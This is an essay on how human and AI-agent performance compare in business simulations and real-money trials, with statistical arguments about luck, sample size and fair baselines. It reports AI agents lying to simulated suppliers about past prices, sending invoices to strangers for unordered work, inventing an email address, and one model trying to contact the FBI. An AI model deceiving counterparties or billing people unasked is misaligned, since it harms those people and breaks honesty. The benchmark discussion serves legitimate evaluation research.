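Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had nine models run a simulated vending machine and then had one person try it.

The player starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots. To buy stock, the player searches the web for wholesalers and emails them. A language model writes the replies, using facts about the real companies. When the goods arrive a few days later, the player tells a separate AI assistant to stock the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. Sales depend on price, variety, weather and the time of year. A model's run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if it fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which counts cash, money still in the machine and unsold goods at their wholesale price.

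Each model played five times, while the person played once, for five hours, with no prior knowledge of the game. The person had the same instructions as the models and also worked by typing messages and choosing tools. The table shows the person and four of the models.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
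| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The person finished behind two models and ahead of seven. Their narrow loss to o3-mini may only reflect the five-hour time limit. Using all 2,000 messages in that time would have meant sending one every nine seconds, so the person presumably ran out of time long before running out of messages. They got through 67 simulated days, and the machine was still selling at the end.

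The models' runs lasted longer than the person's, averaging roughly 107 days for o3-mini and 124 for Claude, based on the figures Backlund and Petersson give for when sales stopped. Net worth therefore grew by about $5.10 a day for the person, $3.80 for o3-mini and $13.80 for Claude. At the same pace, the person would have had about $1,050 after 107 days, more than o3-mini but far less than Claude.

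Claude's average covers five runs. Its net worth rose in only three, so the person beat it in the other two. In its shortest run, Claude mistakenly thought an order had arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. In its best run, it bought more stock than it needed, and that stock counted toward its net worth. Backlund and Petersson judge that the person and Claude were about level on cash alone.

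Vending-Bench also predicts that people's results would vary much less than models' results. That seems likely, since few people would report a vending machine fee to the FBI, as one model tried to do, but one person's game can't show how much people vary. That person, a beginner with an afternoon to play, finished with $844, and by early 2025 two models had done better on average. This single result is weak evidence of how a typical person would do, and even weaker evidence of how someone who had run a vending machine before would do.

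### The $63,000 estimate

Andon Labs has since replaced this test with Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on the money in the bank. In the new version, suppliers may quote absurd prices or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

Andon Labs estimated that a good human player could finish with about $62,700. It started with the most profitable products that models had found, then assumed that the player could bargain suppliers down to half price and use the first 60 days of sales to work out the best way to fill the machine. This gave a profit of about $206 a day for 302 days, on top of the $500 starting balance.

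Leaving out the first two months' profits lowers the estimate, but the other assumptions are optimistic. They require the player to find the right products, halve their cost and keep the machine well stocked for ten months despite late deliveries and failing suppliers. Someone who made half the estimated daily profit would finish with about $31,600. GPT-6 Astra's average balance of $15,515 works out to about $41 a day over the year.

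Epoch AI treats this estimate as "skilled-human performance", but collecting a real human score would take a lot of work. Models need 3,000 to 6,000 messages to finish the year, and a person spending half a minute on each would need 25 to 50 hours.

Astra still led in late September, when Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The older Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182, so newer models don't always do better. Sol came close to Astra's score with model fees of $104 a run, compared with Astra's $810.

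Some of the models lied while bargaining with suppliers. Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had been paying by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers, though Andon Labs reports that Astra never did. This complicates any comparison with people, because players who refuse to lie may pay more for their stock. Others may see no harm in lying to a simulated supplier, even if they would never lie to a real one. Unless players are told what is allowed, their scores will partly depend on how willing they are to lie.

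Chen and colleagues also warn that a supplier played by a language model may reward promises that a real wholesaler would ignore. If so, a half-price deal is easier to get in the simulation than in real life, and even a person who earned $63,000 in the game might earn much less from a real machine.

### MBA students and a battery company

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) used a much larger human sample. It compared 34 models with 249 second-year MBA students from a leading US business school, all playing Back Bay Battery, a game that business schools use to teach strategy.

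The player manages a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At first, an established battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and a newer type, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget between the two. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the older battery, whatever the player does. Supercapacitor sales can grow very fast, but only after several years of steady investment in the right features.

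The research budget can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so a higher forecast allows more research. But a high forecast is also risky, because the game fires a player whose sales fall 50% short of it in any year, or more than 20% short for over three years. Three annual losses in a row also end the game.

The game doesn't tell players whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth in the new technology. Allen and McDonald combined all three into one score. For each measure, they gave 0 to the worst result in the data, 1 to the best and proportional values to those in between:

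scaled result = (result − worst) / (best − worst)

The score is the average of the scaled results for total profit, total revenue (excluding the new battery's final-year sales) and the new battery's final-year sales. A player with the highest profit but the lowest results on the other two measures would score 0.33, while a player halfway up the scale on all three would score 0.5.

Models from 2022 and 2023, such as GPT-3.5, did much worse than the students. Several from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the students' average, and OpenAI's small o3-mini did best. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all from the middle or end of 2025, scored below both the students and some older, lighter models.

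The main reason is that the later models kept investing in the old battery. In one explanation, GPT-5 wrote that it would stop research on the new one "due to long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". These models made high profits but had little revenue from the new battery by the end. The game also tended to fire them early, which further reduced their revenue. When Allen and McDonald turned off firing, the models still made the same mistake.

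The models may have taken profit to be the goal. The prompt asked them only to make the year's strategic decisions, and they would have ranked higher if the score had been profit alone. Allen and McDonald tested this explanation by rerunning the game with a sentence in the prompt that stressed the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, so misunderstanding the goal doesn't explain all of their weakness. But o3-mini, which had been the best player, did much worse and lost its lead, because it spent so heavily on the new battery that the game fired it for its losses.

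The students had some advantages. They were taking a course on how new technologies displace old ones, so they probably expected the twist. They also played at home, where nobody could check whether they used AI, though the later classes were told not to. But they spent only an hour or two on the game and had no grade at stake.

The models also saw a disguised version of the game, in which supercapacitors became "Quantum Storage Cells" and the company became "EnergyCo". When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave a detailed answer that matched public teaching materials. None could say anything useful about the "EnergyCo" version, so the disguise was a sensible precaution. But it also meant that the models, unlike the students, couldn't draw on knowledge of real batteries.

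The students' profits varied widely, so their average is only a rough estimate of how any one student did. The mean profit was $62.1 million with a standard error of $5.1 million, which implies a standard deviation of about $80 million. Many students probably did far worse than the average, and some may well have lost money.

Still, this is the best human figure from any of these simulations, because it covers a large group of beginners and uses only each student's first attempt. It suggests that some models from early 2025 were better at this game than a typical MBA student, and that several stronger models released later that year were worse than that student. The newest model in the study, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so the results don't cover 2026 models. Most second-year MBA students have also worked for several years, so they can't stand in for new graduates.

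### Students and executives at a car company

In an earlier contest, players ran a car company in a simplified simulation of the US market and tried to raise the company's market value without getting fired by a virtual board. Hamza Mudassir and colleagues, who had ties to the University of Cambridge, described it in *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Harvard Business Review, 2024). The 344 human players were students from universities in central and south Asia and senior executives from a south Asian bank.

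OpenAI's GPT-4o then played the same game, and the researchers compared it with four of the people, including the two best students. GPT-4o did better on nearly every business measure, but the board fired the model sooner than it fired the students. GPT-4o had handled sudden shocks badly, such as the collapse in demand during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Beating the top players out of 344 people is much harder than beating their average, so the business results were impressive for a model of that time. The early firing matters just as much, because a company can't benefit from a manager's pricing skill after the manager has gone. But the researchers' start-up had developed the game, so they stood to gain if it looked like a good test. GPT-4o is also long out of date, so the contest shows what was possible in 2024 but doesn't establish how people compare with agents now.

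### A software company that no person has run

Chen and colleagues report no human result for CEO-Bench, their 500-day simulation of a software company. The company's customers belong to 26 groups with different budgets and tastes. A customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum they would accept at its price, and cancels when it no longer does. The agent has to infer these hidden minimums while competitors keep raising customers' expectations.

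Sixteen models played three times each. In even their best runs, only three finished with more than the starting $1 million.

| Player | Cash after best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

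Ranking models by their best run would be unfair to a person who played only once. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. A human founder who played once and finished with $2 million would look far worse than Sol in this table, but would have beaten two of Sol's three runs.

The scoring might also put people at a disadvantage. In their best runs, Sol and Opus 4.8 built a large customer base and then let it fall to zero, ending with plenty of cash. That is a reasonable way to maximize cash on day 500, but it would leave a real owner with almost no business. An experienced manager might keep spending on customers out of habit and end with less cash.

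At the start of every simulated week, the harness wipes the agent's history and leaves only its instructions and a file of its own notes. A person would also remember last week's mistakes without writing them down. But they would need a lot of patience, because even half an hour per simulated week adds up to about 36 hours.

The rule-based program followed a fairly steady routine and beat every model, so a sensible person might beat them too. However, Chen and colleagues tried out many settings beforehand, which a first-time player couldn't do.

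Business Arena and E-Commerce Bench also appear to have no published human scores. Researchers can use them to compare how well models run a shop and see where each model goes wrong, but not to tell whether a human novice would do better.

### Why do people win some games and lose others?

GPT-4o appears in three of these comparisons, with very different results. It was better than the average MBA student at running the battery company, and it beat strong human players on most measures at the car company. In the vending machine business, it finished with well under half of what one beginner had.

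The format of the games could explain this. In Back Bay Battery, a program gives the model all the information for the year, and the model returns 14 numbers and an explanation. It does this at most eight times, and can try again if its answer breaks the budget. The vending machine game requires hundreds of small steps, many of which depend on remembering an earlier one. Backlund and Petersson found that models tended to fail by misreading delivery dates or forgetting orders, mistakes an ordinary person would seldom make. GPT-4o may have been good at judging a summarized business situation but bad at running a business from day to day.

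Later models have improved greatly at the long games, but some of them did worse at running the battery company. The two tasks require different abilities, and a person's advantage in one doesn't predict an advantage in the other.

Even two long games can give opposite results. The beginner lost to two models at the vending machine game, but people easily beat much newer models in MerchantBench. The difference is more likely to come from how long people had to play, how well the interface suited them or how much each game rewards careful attention than from the MerchantBench novices being that much more talented. With only one person in the vending machine game and three in MerchantBench, there are too few players to tell which.

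### How much choice does each game leave?

Players of Back Bay Battery have very little choice of action. The company, its two products and its three markets are set in advance, and players enter only 14 numbers for each of eight years, or 112 in a full game. But the game doesn't specify what counts as success, and this is where the later models lost points.

Vending-Bench 2 does the opposite, setting one definite goal but letting the agent freely choose products and suppliers. CEO-Bench sets an equally definite goal and involves many more decisions, including which groups of customers to pursue and how to advertise to each. But the agent can't invent a different product. Chen and colleagues represent the product by its quality alone, because they found no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for changing it.

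Players can't choose the type of business in other simulations either. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer vending simulation, describes Business Arena as one shop that sells across borders and E-Commerce Bench as up to four online stores that share a warehouse. In none of these simulations can the player choose to offer translations instead of running a shop, as one agent did in Andon Labs' real-money trial.

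The human figures are less relevant to the graduate argument than they look. A graduate who has to "make money" must find something that strangers want, but the simulations mostly supply willing customers. People walk past the vending machine and buy soda if the price is reasonable. In CEO-Bench, advertising brings in potential customers at a rate set by a formula. The simulations leave out most of what the agents failed at in Make Me a Million-Bench. Someone who did well at the battery company might also fail to sell funeral programs to strangers in three days, as the agents did.

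A simulation that let players choose any business would be hard to build, because the designer would have to know how customers would respond to each one. The original Vending-Bench partly solves this problem by using GPT-4o to estimate a new product's normal price, how many would sell at that price and how strongly sales would react to a price change. A designer could use a model to estimate demand for whole businesses in the same way. But players would then be competing to match a language model's predictions of what people want, and agents might well be better at that than graduates, even if they were worse at selling to real people.

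## Can profit tell skill from luck?

Two equally good shopkeepers can end the same week with very different profits because one happened to get a large order. Over hundreds of weeks, these differences would mostly even out. But the real-money trials of AI agents have involved a handful of businesses, many run for only a few days.

### The same player, different results

It is hard to know how much of the difference between people's profits is luck. The 249 MBA students who ran the simulated battery company all faced the same market, yet the standard deviation of their profits was larger than their average profit. Some of them were presumably better at the game than others. To isolate luck, a researcher would need the same student to play twice and learn nothing in between.

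A model can trade the same market period more than once, and its results can vary widely. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had language models trade US stocks on past data. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, ended 5.2 points apart on average. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that the same model trading on identical market data could have a Sharpe ratio anywhere from −1, a clear loss, to +2, better than most professional investors achieve. The Sharpe ratio divides an investment's return above a safe rate by how much that return fluctuates.

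Those gaps appear even when the market is held fixed, and a real business also depends on whether the market is good or bad for everyone. Wang's agents bought the stocks with the most positive news, but they earned as much when Wang took the headlines away, so their profit didn't come from reading the news. Claude's business Santa Picked Up made four sales in the first days of the Christmas season and would probably have made none in March.

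### What fifteen failures can rule out

All fifteen businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost money, which sounds conclusive. Suppose, though, that each business had the same chance *p* of making a profit and that the results were independent. The chance that *n* businesses all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

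*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If the true success rate were 18%, fifteen straight failures would happen one time in twenty. The results fit a rate of zero better, but they don't rule out 18%. Each model had only five businesses, so its results alone don't rule out even 45%.

If one graduate in ten would make a profit under the same conditions as the agents, a group of fifteen would all fail about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). Fifteen failures by agents therefore can't show that agents are worse than such graduates.

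The evidence is weaker still because the businesses weren't fully independent. Five of them shared each model, so a mistake that Claude tends to make could sink all five of Claude's. All fifteen also ran in the same week. A standard correction for this kind of overlap replaces the number of attempts with an effective number:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of businesses per model and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* were 0.5, the fifteen businesses would give as much information as five independent ones, and the highest success rate compatible with the data would rise from 18% to 45%.

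Nobody has measured *ρ* for businesses run by the same model, but there is a related estimate from forecasting. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) cites a finding that ten agents built on one model have the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, which implies a *ρ* of nearly 0.7. Those agents were presumably forecasting the same events, whereas Claude's five businesses sold different things to different people, so the businesses' results were probably less correlated.

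The same paper reports that the best agent on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, won a medal in 16.9% of them with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. If each attempt had an independent 16.9% chance of winning a medal, eight attempts would have produced at least one 77% of the time. The actual figure is probably lower because some competitions are much harder than others, so an agent that fails once at a hard one usually fails again. Similarly, letting an agent try eight different business ideas would reveal more about it than having it relaunch one bad idea eight times.

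### How many attempts would a comparison need?

Showing that people and agents differ takes far more attempts than most trials have had. If their true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of attempts needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). Telling a 10% success rate from a 5% one then takes 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or roughly 430, attempts per group.

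The fifteen businesses lost an average of $183 each, so 430 agent businesses would lose about $79,000, plus the cost of running the models. Paying 430 graduates $15 an hour for 77 hours would cost about $500,000. Detecting a bigger difference would take far fewer attempts: about 20 per group if half of the graduates and a tenth of the agents would make a profit. A small trial can therefore show that graduates are far better or far worse than agents, but it can't show which group is better if the difference is small.

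Dollar amounts contain more information than a count of profitable businesses, but they don't help much with only five businesses per model. Based on the individual results Andon Labs published, Claude's average loss was $113 larger than GPT-6.2 Astra's, with a standard error of about $88, so the gap could easily be chance. Gemini's average loss was $167 larger than Astra's, with a standard error of about $54. That gap is harder to explain by chance, but Gemini also spent about three times as much, so the gap may be due more to its willingness to spend than to its business sense.

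### When one success dominates

Averages are also misleading when a few attempts do very well. Imagine ten graduates and ten agents who each start a business:

| | Graduates | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Nine lose $100, one makes $5,000 | All ten make $50 |
| Average profit | $410 | $50 |
| Median profit | −$100 | $50 |
| Share who made a profit | 10% | 100% |

The graduates' average is eight times the agents', but it depends entirely on one person. If each graduate had a 10% chance of the big success, a new trial with ten graduates would have no such success 35% of the time. The graduates would then lose an average of $100, and the agents would look better.

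Which figure to use depends on who needs it. An investor who backs all ten graduates receives the total, so the average matters most, even though it is noisy. Someone who can make only one attempt learns more from the median, which shows what a typical attempt would bring. The success rate is best for someone who only needs to clear a threshold, such as covering the rent, but it counts a $1 profit the same as a $5,000 profit and so would hide the graduates' one real achievement.

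A single large loss can distort an average too. Claude's funeral business accounted for half of its five businesses' total loss. The average loss across the five was $203, but the median was $134.

### Why doing nothing can win

An agent with no expenses can guarantee a profit of zero by doing nothing. In a short contest scored on profit, that baseline can be hard to beat.

One reason is that businesses usually spend money before they earn any. Suppose an agent pays $200 to set up a shop and then clears $10 a day. After three days it is $170 behind an agent that did nothing. It catches up on day 20, and after a year it is $3,450 ahead. Which agent ranks higher therefore depends on how long the contest lasts, even if both make the same decisions as before.

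The other reason is luck. Suppose each business has a 10% chance of making $2,000 and a 90% chance of losing $200. It earns $20 on average, so starting one is slightly better than not starting one. But if an agent starts five, there is a 59% chance that all of them fail and it finishes behind an agent that started none.

Faisal notes that the ranking in Make Me a Million-Bench favored caution over enterprise. Astra's first place doesn't show whether its caution was wise. An agent that rejects only bad bets and an agent that rejects every bet will look the same if no good bet turns up within three days. To tell them apart, testers would need to include some bets that are clearly worth taking.

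Designers can also make agents lose money by doing nothing. In Business Arena, the simulated shop described by Pan and colleagues, a fixed daily overhead reduces unused cash. Qwen 3.7 Max used only 22% of its starting capital there, which counts as a weakness. The overhead is reasonable for a shop that pays rent, but it would be artificial for an agent with a laptop and a bank account.

Each test needs its own do-nothing result, because the result can vary even within one test. In the customer-service test τ-bench, the do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks but only 6% of the retail tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

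### Two charity fundraisers

The AI Village has twice told its agents to raise money for charity, with the two attempts a year apart. This is the closest thing to a repeated real-world trial, and the newer, more capable models raised about a quarter as much as the earlier ones.

The 2025 fundraiser began with four agents: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1. They worked for about two hours a day and could choose their own charity. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, answered questions from the public and sent out a press release. GPT-4o kept putting itself to sleep, and Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot. During the fundraiser, the team replaced every agent except Claude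 3.7 Sonnet with a newer model.

The agents wasted much of their time. According to *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, a summary Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for AI Digest, which runs the AI Village, several agents kept typing an email's subject into the recipient field. They also wrote dozens of planning documents, many of which they couldn't share with each other.

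The 2026 fundraiser marked the project's first anniversary and supported Doctors Without Borders. The agents included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the team aimed for a similar number of hours. They set a goal of $5,000 and raised $510 from 17 donors.

They produced far more than the 2025 agents had. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, another model-written summary, lists a 29-page campaign site, two videos, a trivia quiz, a memory game and a poem that the agents would release when donations reached $500. For weeks they also believed they were ahead of the 2025 agents, because they had mistaken $232 shown on a page about the 2025 fundraiser for its total. An organizer corrected them when they had raised about $300, and they then collected another $210.

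### Why did better models raise less?

In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop in money raised mainly to a smaller and less excited audience. In 2025, most of the money came from people who were watching the agents. By 2026, many people were using agents at work, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

The public could also no longer talk to the agents in their chat room. In 2025, visitors had pointed out mistakes, such as an email address that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had invented. But they had also asked the agents to play Wordle, watch cat videos and program an arcade game, so it's unclear whether they helped the agents more than they distracted them. Closing the chat may have mattered more because people who spend a long time talking to an agent are presumably more likely to donate.

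People still helped the agents in 2026. One supporter told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which the agent had assumed was impossible. The same person reported broken links, objected to a misleading thank-you letter generator and suggested making a game.

Another difference is that the agents needed approval for all unsolicited outreach to humans, as Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*. Several requests were still pending at that point, and a software bug later lost a full day's requests. An agent that has to wait for permission to approach donors will probably raise less, however capable it is.

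The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which don't usually have money to give. On one blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. This looks like a plain failure of judgment, and it is the clearest mark against the agents in the result. But the outreach rule pushed them toward this, since agent platforms were among the few places they could post freely while they waited.

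Chance could also have played a part. The 17 donors gave an average of $30, and three gifts of $500 would have closed the gap between the two years.

The drop from $1,984 to $510 is very weak evidence that newer models are worse at raising money, and Tekofsky rejects that conclusion. The drop doesn't show that they are better either. The charity, the audience, the chat and the rules changed along with the models, and a later fundraiser can't repeat the novelty of the first one run by AI. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about open-world evaluations in general. The information available online grows, so the same test is no longer comparable a year later.

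### Is $8.27 an hour bad?

One forum post estimated that the 2025 agents raised $8.27 per hour of work, dividing $1,984 by 240 hours (four agents working two hours a day for 30 days). It concluded that human fundraisers needn't worry about AI replacing them soon.

The number of hours is uncertain. AI Digest lists 66 "agent hours" over 38 days, which would give about $30 an hour. But those 66 hours are probably the time the AI Village was running, with four agents working at once. The total would then be 264 agent hours, and the rate about $7.50. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised nearly all the donations, it raised up to $33 an hour over its roughly 60 hours.

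A bigger problem is that the estimate includes no human fundraisers. The donation page *Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)* allows a rough comparison, listing the 2026 agents' campaign at $505 from 16 supporters and a campaign called NetHackathon X at $1,050 from 15. But the page doesn't show how long NetHackathon X's organizers worked. They raised $105 an hour if they spent 10 hours on it, but $5.25 an hour, less than the agents' hourly rate in 2025, if they spent 200.

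An hourly rate also doesn't account for costs or for donations people would have made anyway. The $1,984 is the total before subtracting the cost of running the models, and it ignores the time of the staff and visitors who helped. Some donors may have given because they enjoyed watching AI agents, which a human volunteer couldn't offer, and others may have been going to give to charity that month anyway. A professional fundraiser might also raise very little in the first 60 hours, because much of the job is building relationships with people who give later.

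The estimate does support the narrower conclusion that a charity would have lost money if it had paid someone $15 an hour to do the four agents' work for the same number of hours.

### What to measure besides profit

Testers can learn more from the same trial by counting things that happen more often than a profit. Claude's businesses made 11 sales from roughly 650 clicks on advertisements. If each click was an independent chance of a sale, the true rate was probably between 0.9% and 3%. That range excludes the 4% that Faisal gives for a typical human-run shop, even though the five final balances show almost nothing about how Claude compares with people. (The clicks came from several different businesses, so the real range is somewhat wider, and established shops have other advantages.)

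Milestones show how far an attempt got. For an online business, they might be a working shop, a hundred visitors, a sale to a stranger, and a sale that is profitable after counting the cost of winning the customer. Claude's funeral business made a sale to a stranger but not a profitable one, while most of Bottleneck Labs' agents never reached a hundred visitors. The same milestones could be used for a graduate's business.

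Milestones only help if they measure progress toward the goal. The 2026 fundraisers would have scored very well on pages built and comments posted. Kapoor and colleagues' agent reached its milestone when Apple published its app, but the app's sound switch did nothing. Testers should also choose milestones in advance, or they may be tempted to pick the ones the agent reached.

Another option is to judge the decisions themselves. Reviewers would see what the agent or graduate knew at the time but not the outcome, because people tend to think better of a decision that happened to work. They would also need to avoid guessing which ideas will succeed, since even the YouWiN! judges couldn't predict that.

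Reviewers can judge plain errors with more confidence. In one Business Arena run, MiniMax M2.5 set a single price for each product in every country, although it had identified that delivery costs differed. As a result, 98 of its 142 orders sold for less than the goods cost to buy and deliver. That single run provides 142 observations of its pricing but only one final balance. DeepSeek V4 Pro found that it lacked a required certificate but never applied for it, and incurred $80,000 in fines. GPT-5.6 Sol tested three small advertising campaigns, stopped two that were losing money and cut the third to $2 a day, after which that campaign became profitable. GLM-5.2 also found that it was advertising at a loss, but kept restarting the campaign.

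In a simulator, testers can also replay a decision. Pan and colleagues can save the whole state of the shop, including the agent's memory, and continue from it several times. They used this to search for good runs with Qwen 3.8 Max, repeatedly trying several continuations and keeping the best ones. The shop finished with $108,878 when they chose among the continuations every five days, and with $93,111 when they chose every day, which is about the same as the best of six ordinary runs. This is one case with one model, but it suggests that a day's results are a poor guide even to which of several decisions was best, since goods bought today may not sell until next week.

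Repeated runs are still necessary. Pan and colleagues ran each model ten times and found that 51% of all runs lost money. When they split the ten runs into two sets of five, the two rankings of the fifteen models agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.9. On Vending-Bench 2, where each model plays five times, GPT-6 Astra's lead of about $4,300 over Claude Opus 5 is larger than their combined margins of error. Opus 5's lead of $245 over Claude Opus 4.7 is far too small to tell the two models apart.

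Five or ten runs can be enough in a simulator partly because every run takes place in the same simulated market. Repeating the runs averages out chance differences in the model's behavior but not the effect of that particular market, so a model that happens to suit it will look good every time. Wang therefore tested agents in a rising market, a falling one and a crash. A business trial could similarly start some shops in December and others in March.

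Testers should report the failures along with the best run. Kapoor and colleagues recommend giving a success rate for the money spent, where feasible. An agent that made $5,000 once in fifty attempts and lost $183 in each of the other 49 would have lost about $4,000 overall.

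## What would a fair human baseline have to control for?

Repeating a trial averages out luck but doesn't correct for unequal conditions. If graduates could sell to their friends while agents kept failing checks meant to block bots, a thousand attempts by each would only measure the effect of those conditions more precisely.

Test conditions can determine whether people or AI models score higher. In *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 153 people answered questions about pictures. They were right 67% of the time when they saw a picture for 80 milliseconds before getting the question, and 81% of the time when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of the 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second.

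Testers seldom report such conditions. Kang and colleagues reviewed the reports for 101 benchmarks of this kind. Only 49 included a human baseline, 28 of those didn't say how many people took part, and just one stated a time limit. The studies may have been careful, but readers can't confirm that from the reports.

Following *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, would fill most of these gaps. Under it, testers should describe the participants and report how much the scores varied, how much time people had and used, what resources they could use, what motivated them, and how their test differed from the AI's. Testers with no human baseline should explain why. These requirements also suit a business trial, but they cover only reporting, so a badly run trial could still meet them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*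 (2025) found noticeable gaps in three companies' reports from spring 2025, before the standard came out.

### Which differences should stay?

A fair trial keeps some differences between people and agents. For example, it doesn't make the agent type at human speed or stop at night, because the agent that an owner could use wouldn't have those limits.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend deciding which human strengths and weaknesses a test should measure and controlling for the others. They tested how well people and an image-recognition program could learn a new kind of object from one example. The objects were computer-generated shapes that nobody had seen before, so past experience couldn't help people. Blurred reminders stayed on the screen, so a poor memory wouldn't hurt them much. On the easier questions, people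 were right 96% of the time and the program 54%. Experience and memory are unlikely to explain that gap, although Cowley and colleagues admit that perfect control is impossible.

A business trial can usefully control for differences between people and agents that an owner could easily remove. An owner can give an agent a bank account in an afternoon, so a trial that withholds one mostly measures the effect of the tester's omission. An agent's speed should count in the result, because no owner could get a graduate to write fifty web pages in an hour.

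Friends and family are harder to classify. They may well help a graduate make money, but their purchases reveal little about whether she can sell to strangers. Whether to allow them depends on whether the tester wants to measure her ability to make money or her ability to sell to strangers.

### Participants

Recruitment alone can make graduates look good or bad. An advertisement for people who want to start a business will attract graduates with ideas and savings, while an offer of a week's computer work will probably attract more typical graduates. Testers should publish the advertisement and disclose anything that skews the sample, such as recruiting at a single university. Cowley and colleagues add that participants should be new to the task and come from outside the research team, whose members already have ideas about how to do it.

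Testing several groups of people is more informative than testing one. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, includes separate groups of 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. In a business trial, adding a group of experienced founders would show how much experience helps. If the founders did no better than the graduates, inexperience would be an unlikely explanation for the graduates' losses.

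Participants also need a reason to try. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed how researchers pay people in studies of decisions made with AI. Of 88 papers, 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus, and 41 mentioned only base pay. Researchers usually didn't explain the amount. *M3-BENCH* (2026) compares people and models in games that mix cooperation and competition. It pays people an hourly rate and treats the lack of a performance bonus as a limitation.

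The form of the bonus matters too. A sample report in *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes experts who earn $200 an hour, plus $50, $100 or $200 for scoring above 60%, 70% or 80%. Thresholds work well for an exam, but in a business they encourage gambling. Someone who is $30 short of a bonus on the last day might as well spend everything on advertising. A bonus that rises and falls steadily with profit avoids this:

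bonus = $500 + 0.5 × profit

With a $1,000 stake, a person who loses everything gets no bonus, a person who spends nothing gets $500, and a person who makes $200 gets $600.

Some people will quit, probably more often when they are losing money, so leaving them out would make graduates look better than they are. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, screened for people likely to stay. In their trial of AI business advice in Kenya, owners had to complete three surveys before the researchers assigned them to a group, and 97% of those who did completed all four later surveys. A paid practice session could screen people in the same way, though the remaining group would be more persistent than graduates in general. The results should include the final balance of anyone who still quits.

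### Instructions

A person and an agent can read the same instruction and infer different rules. Few graduates told to "make as much money as you can" would think they were allowed to bill strangers for work nobody ordered. Two of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents, Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5, sent such bills. Grok 4.5 sent invoices totaling $81 after reaching its email limit.

Written rules should cover uninvited messages, invoices, refunds and false statements, and they should be the same for human and AI participants. Explicit rules make the trial less informative about how an agent behaves without them, though testers can recover some of that information by counting violations. Testers should also subtract any revenue that a violation brings in.

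The rules also need a pilot run, which would catch some of the ambiguities. GPT-6.2 Astra turned customers away because it read a delivery rule too literally, and a cautious graduate might have done the same. If a participant asks what a rule means during the trial, the testers can send the answer to everyone, including the agents.

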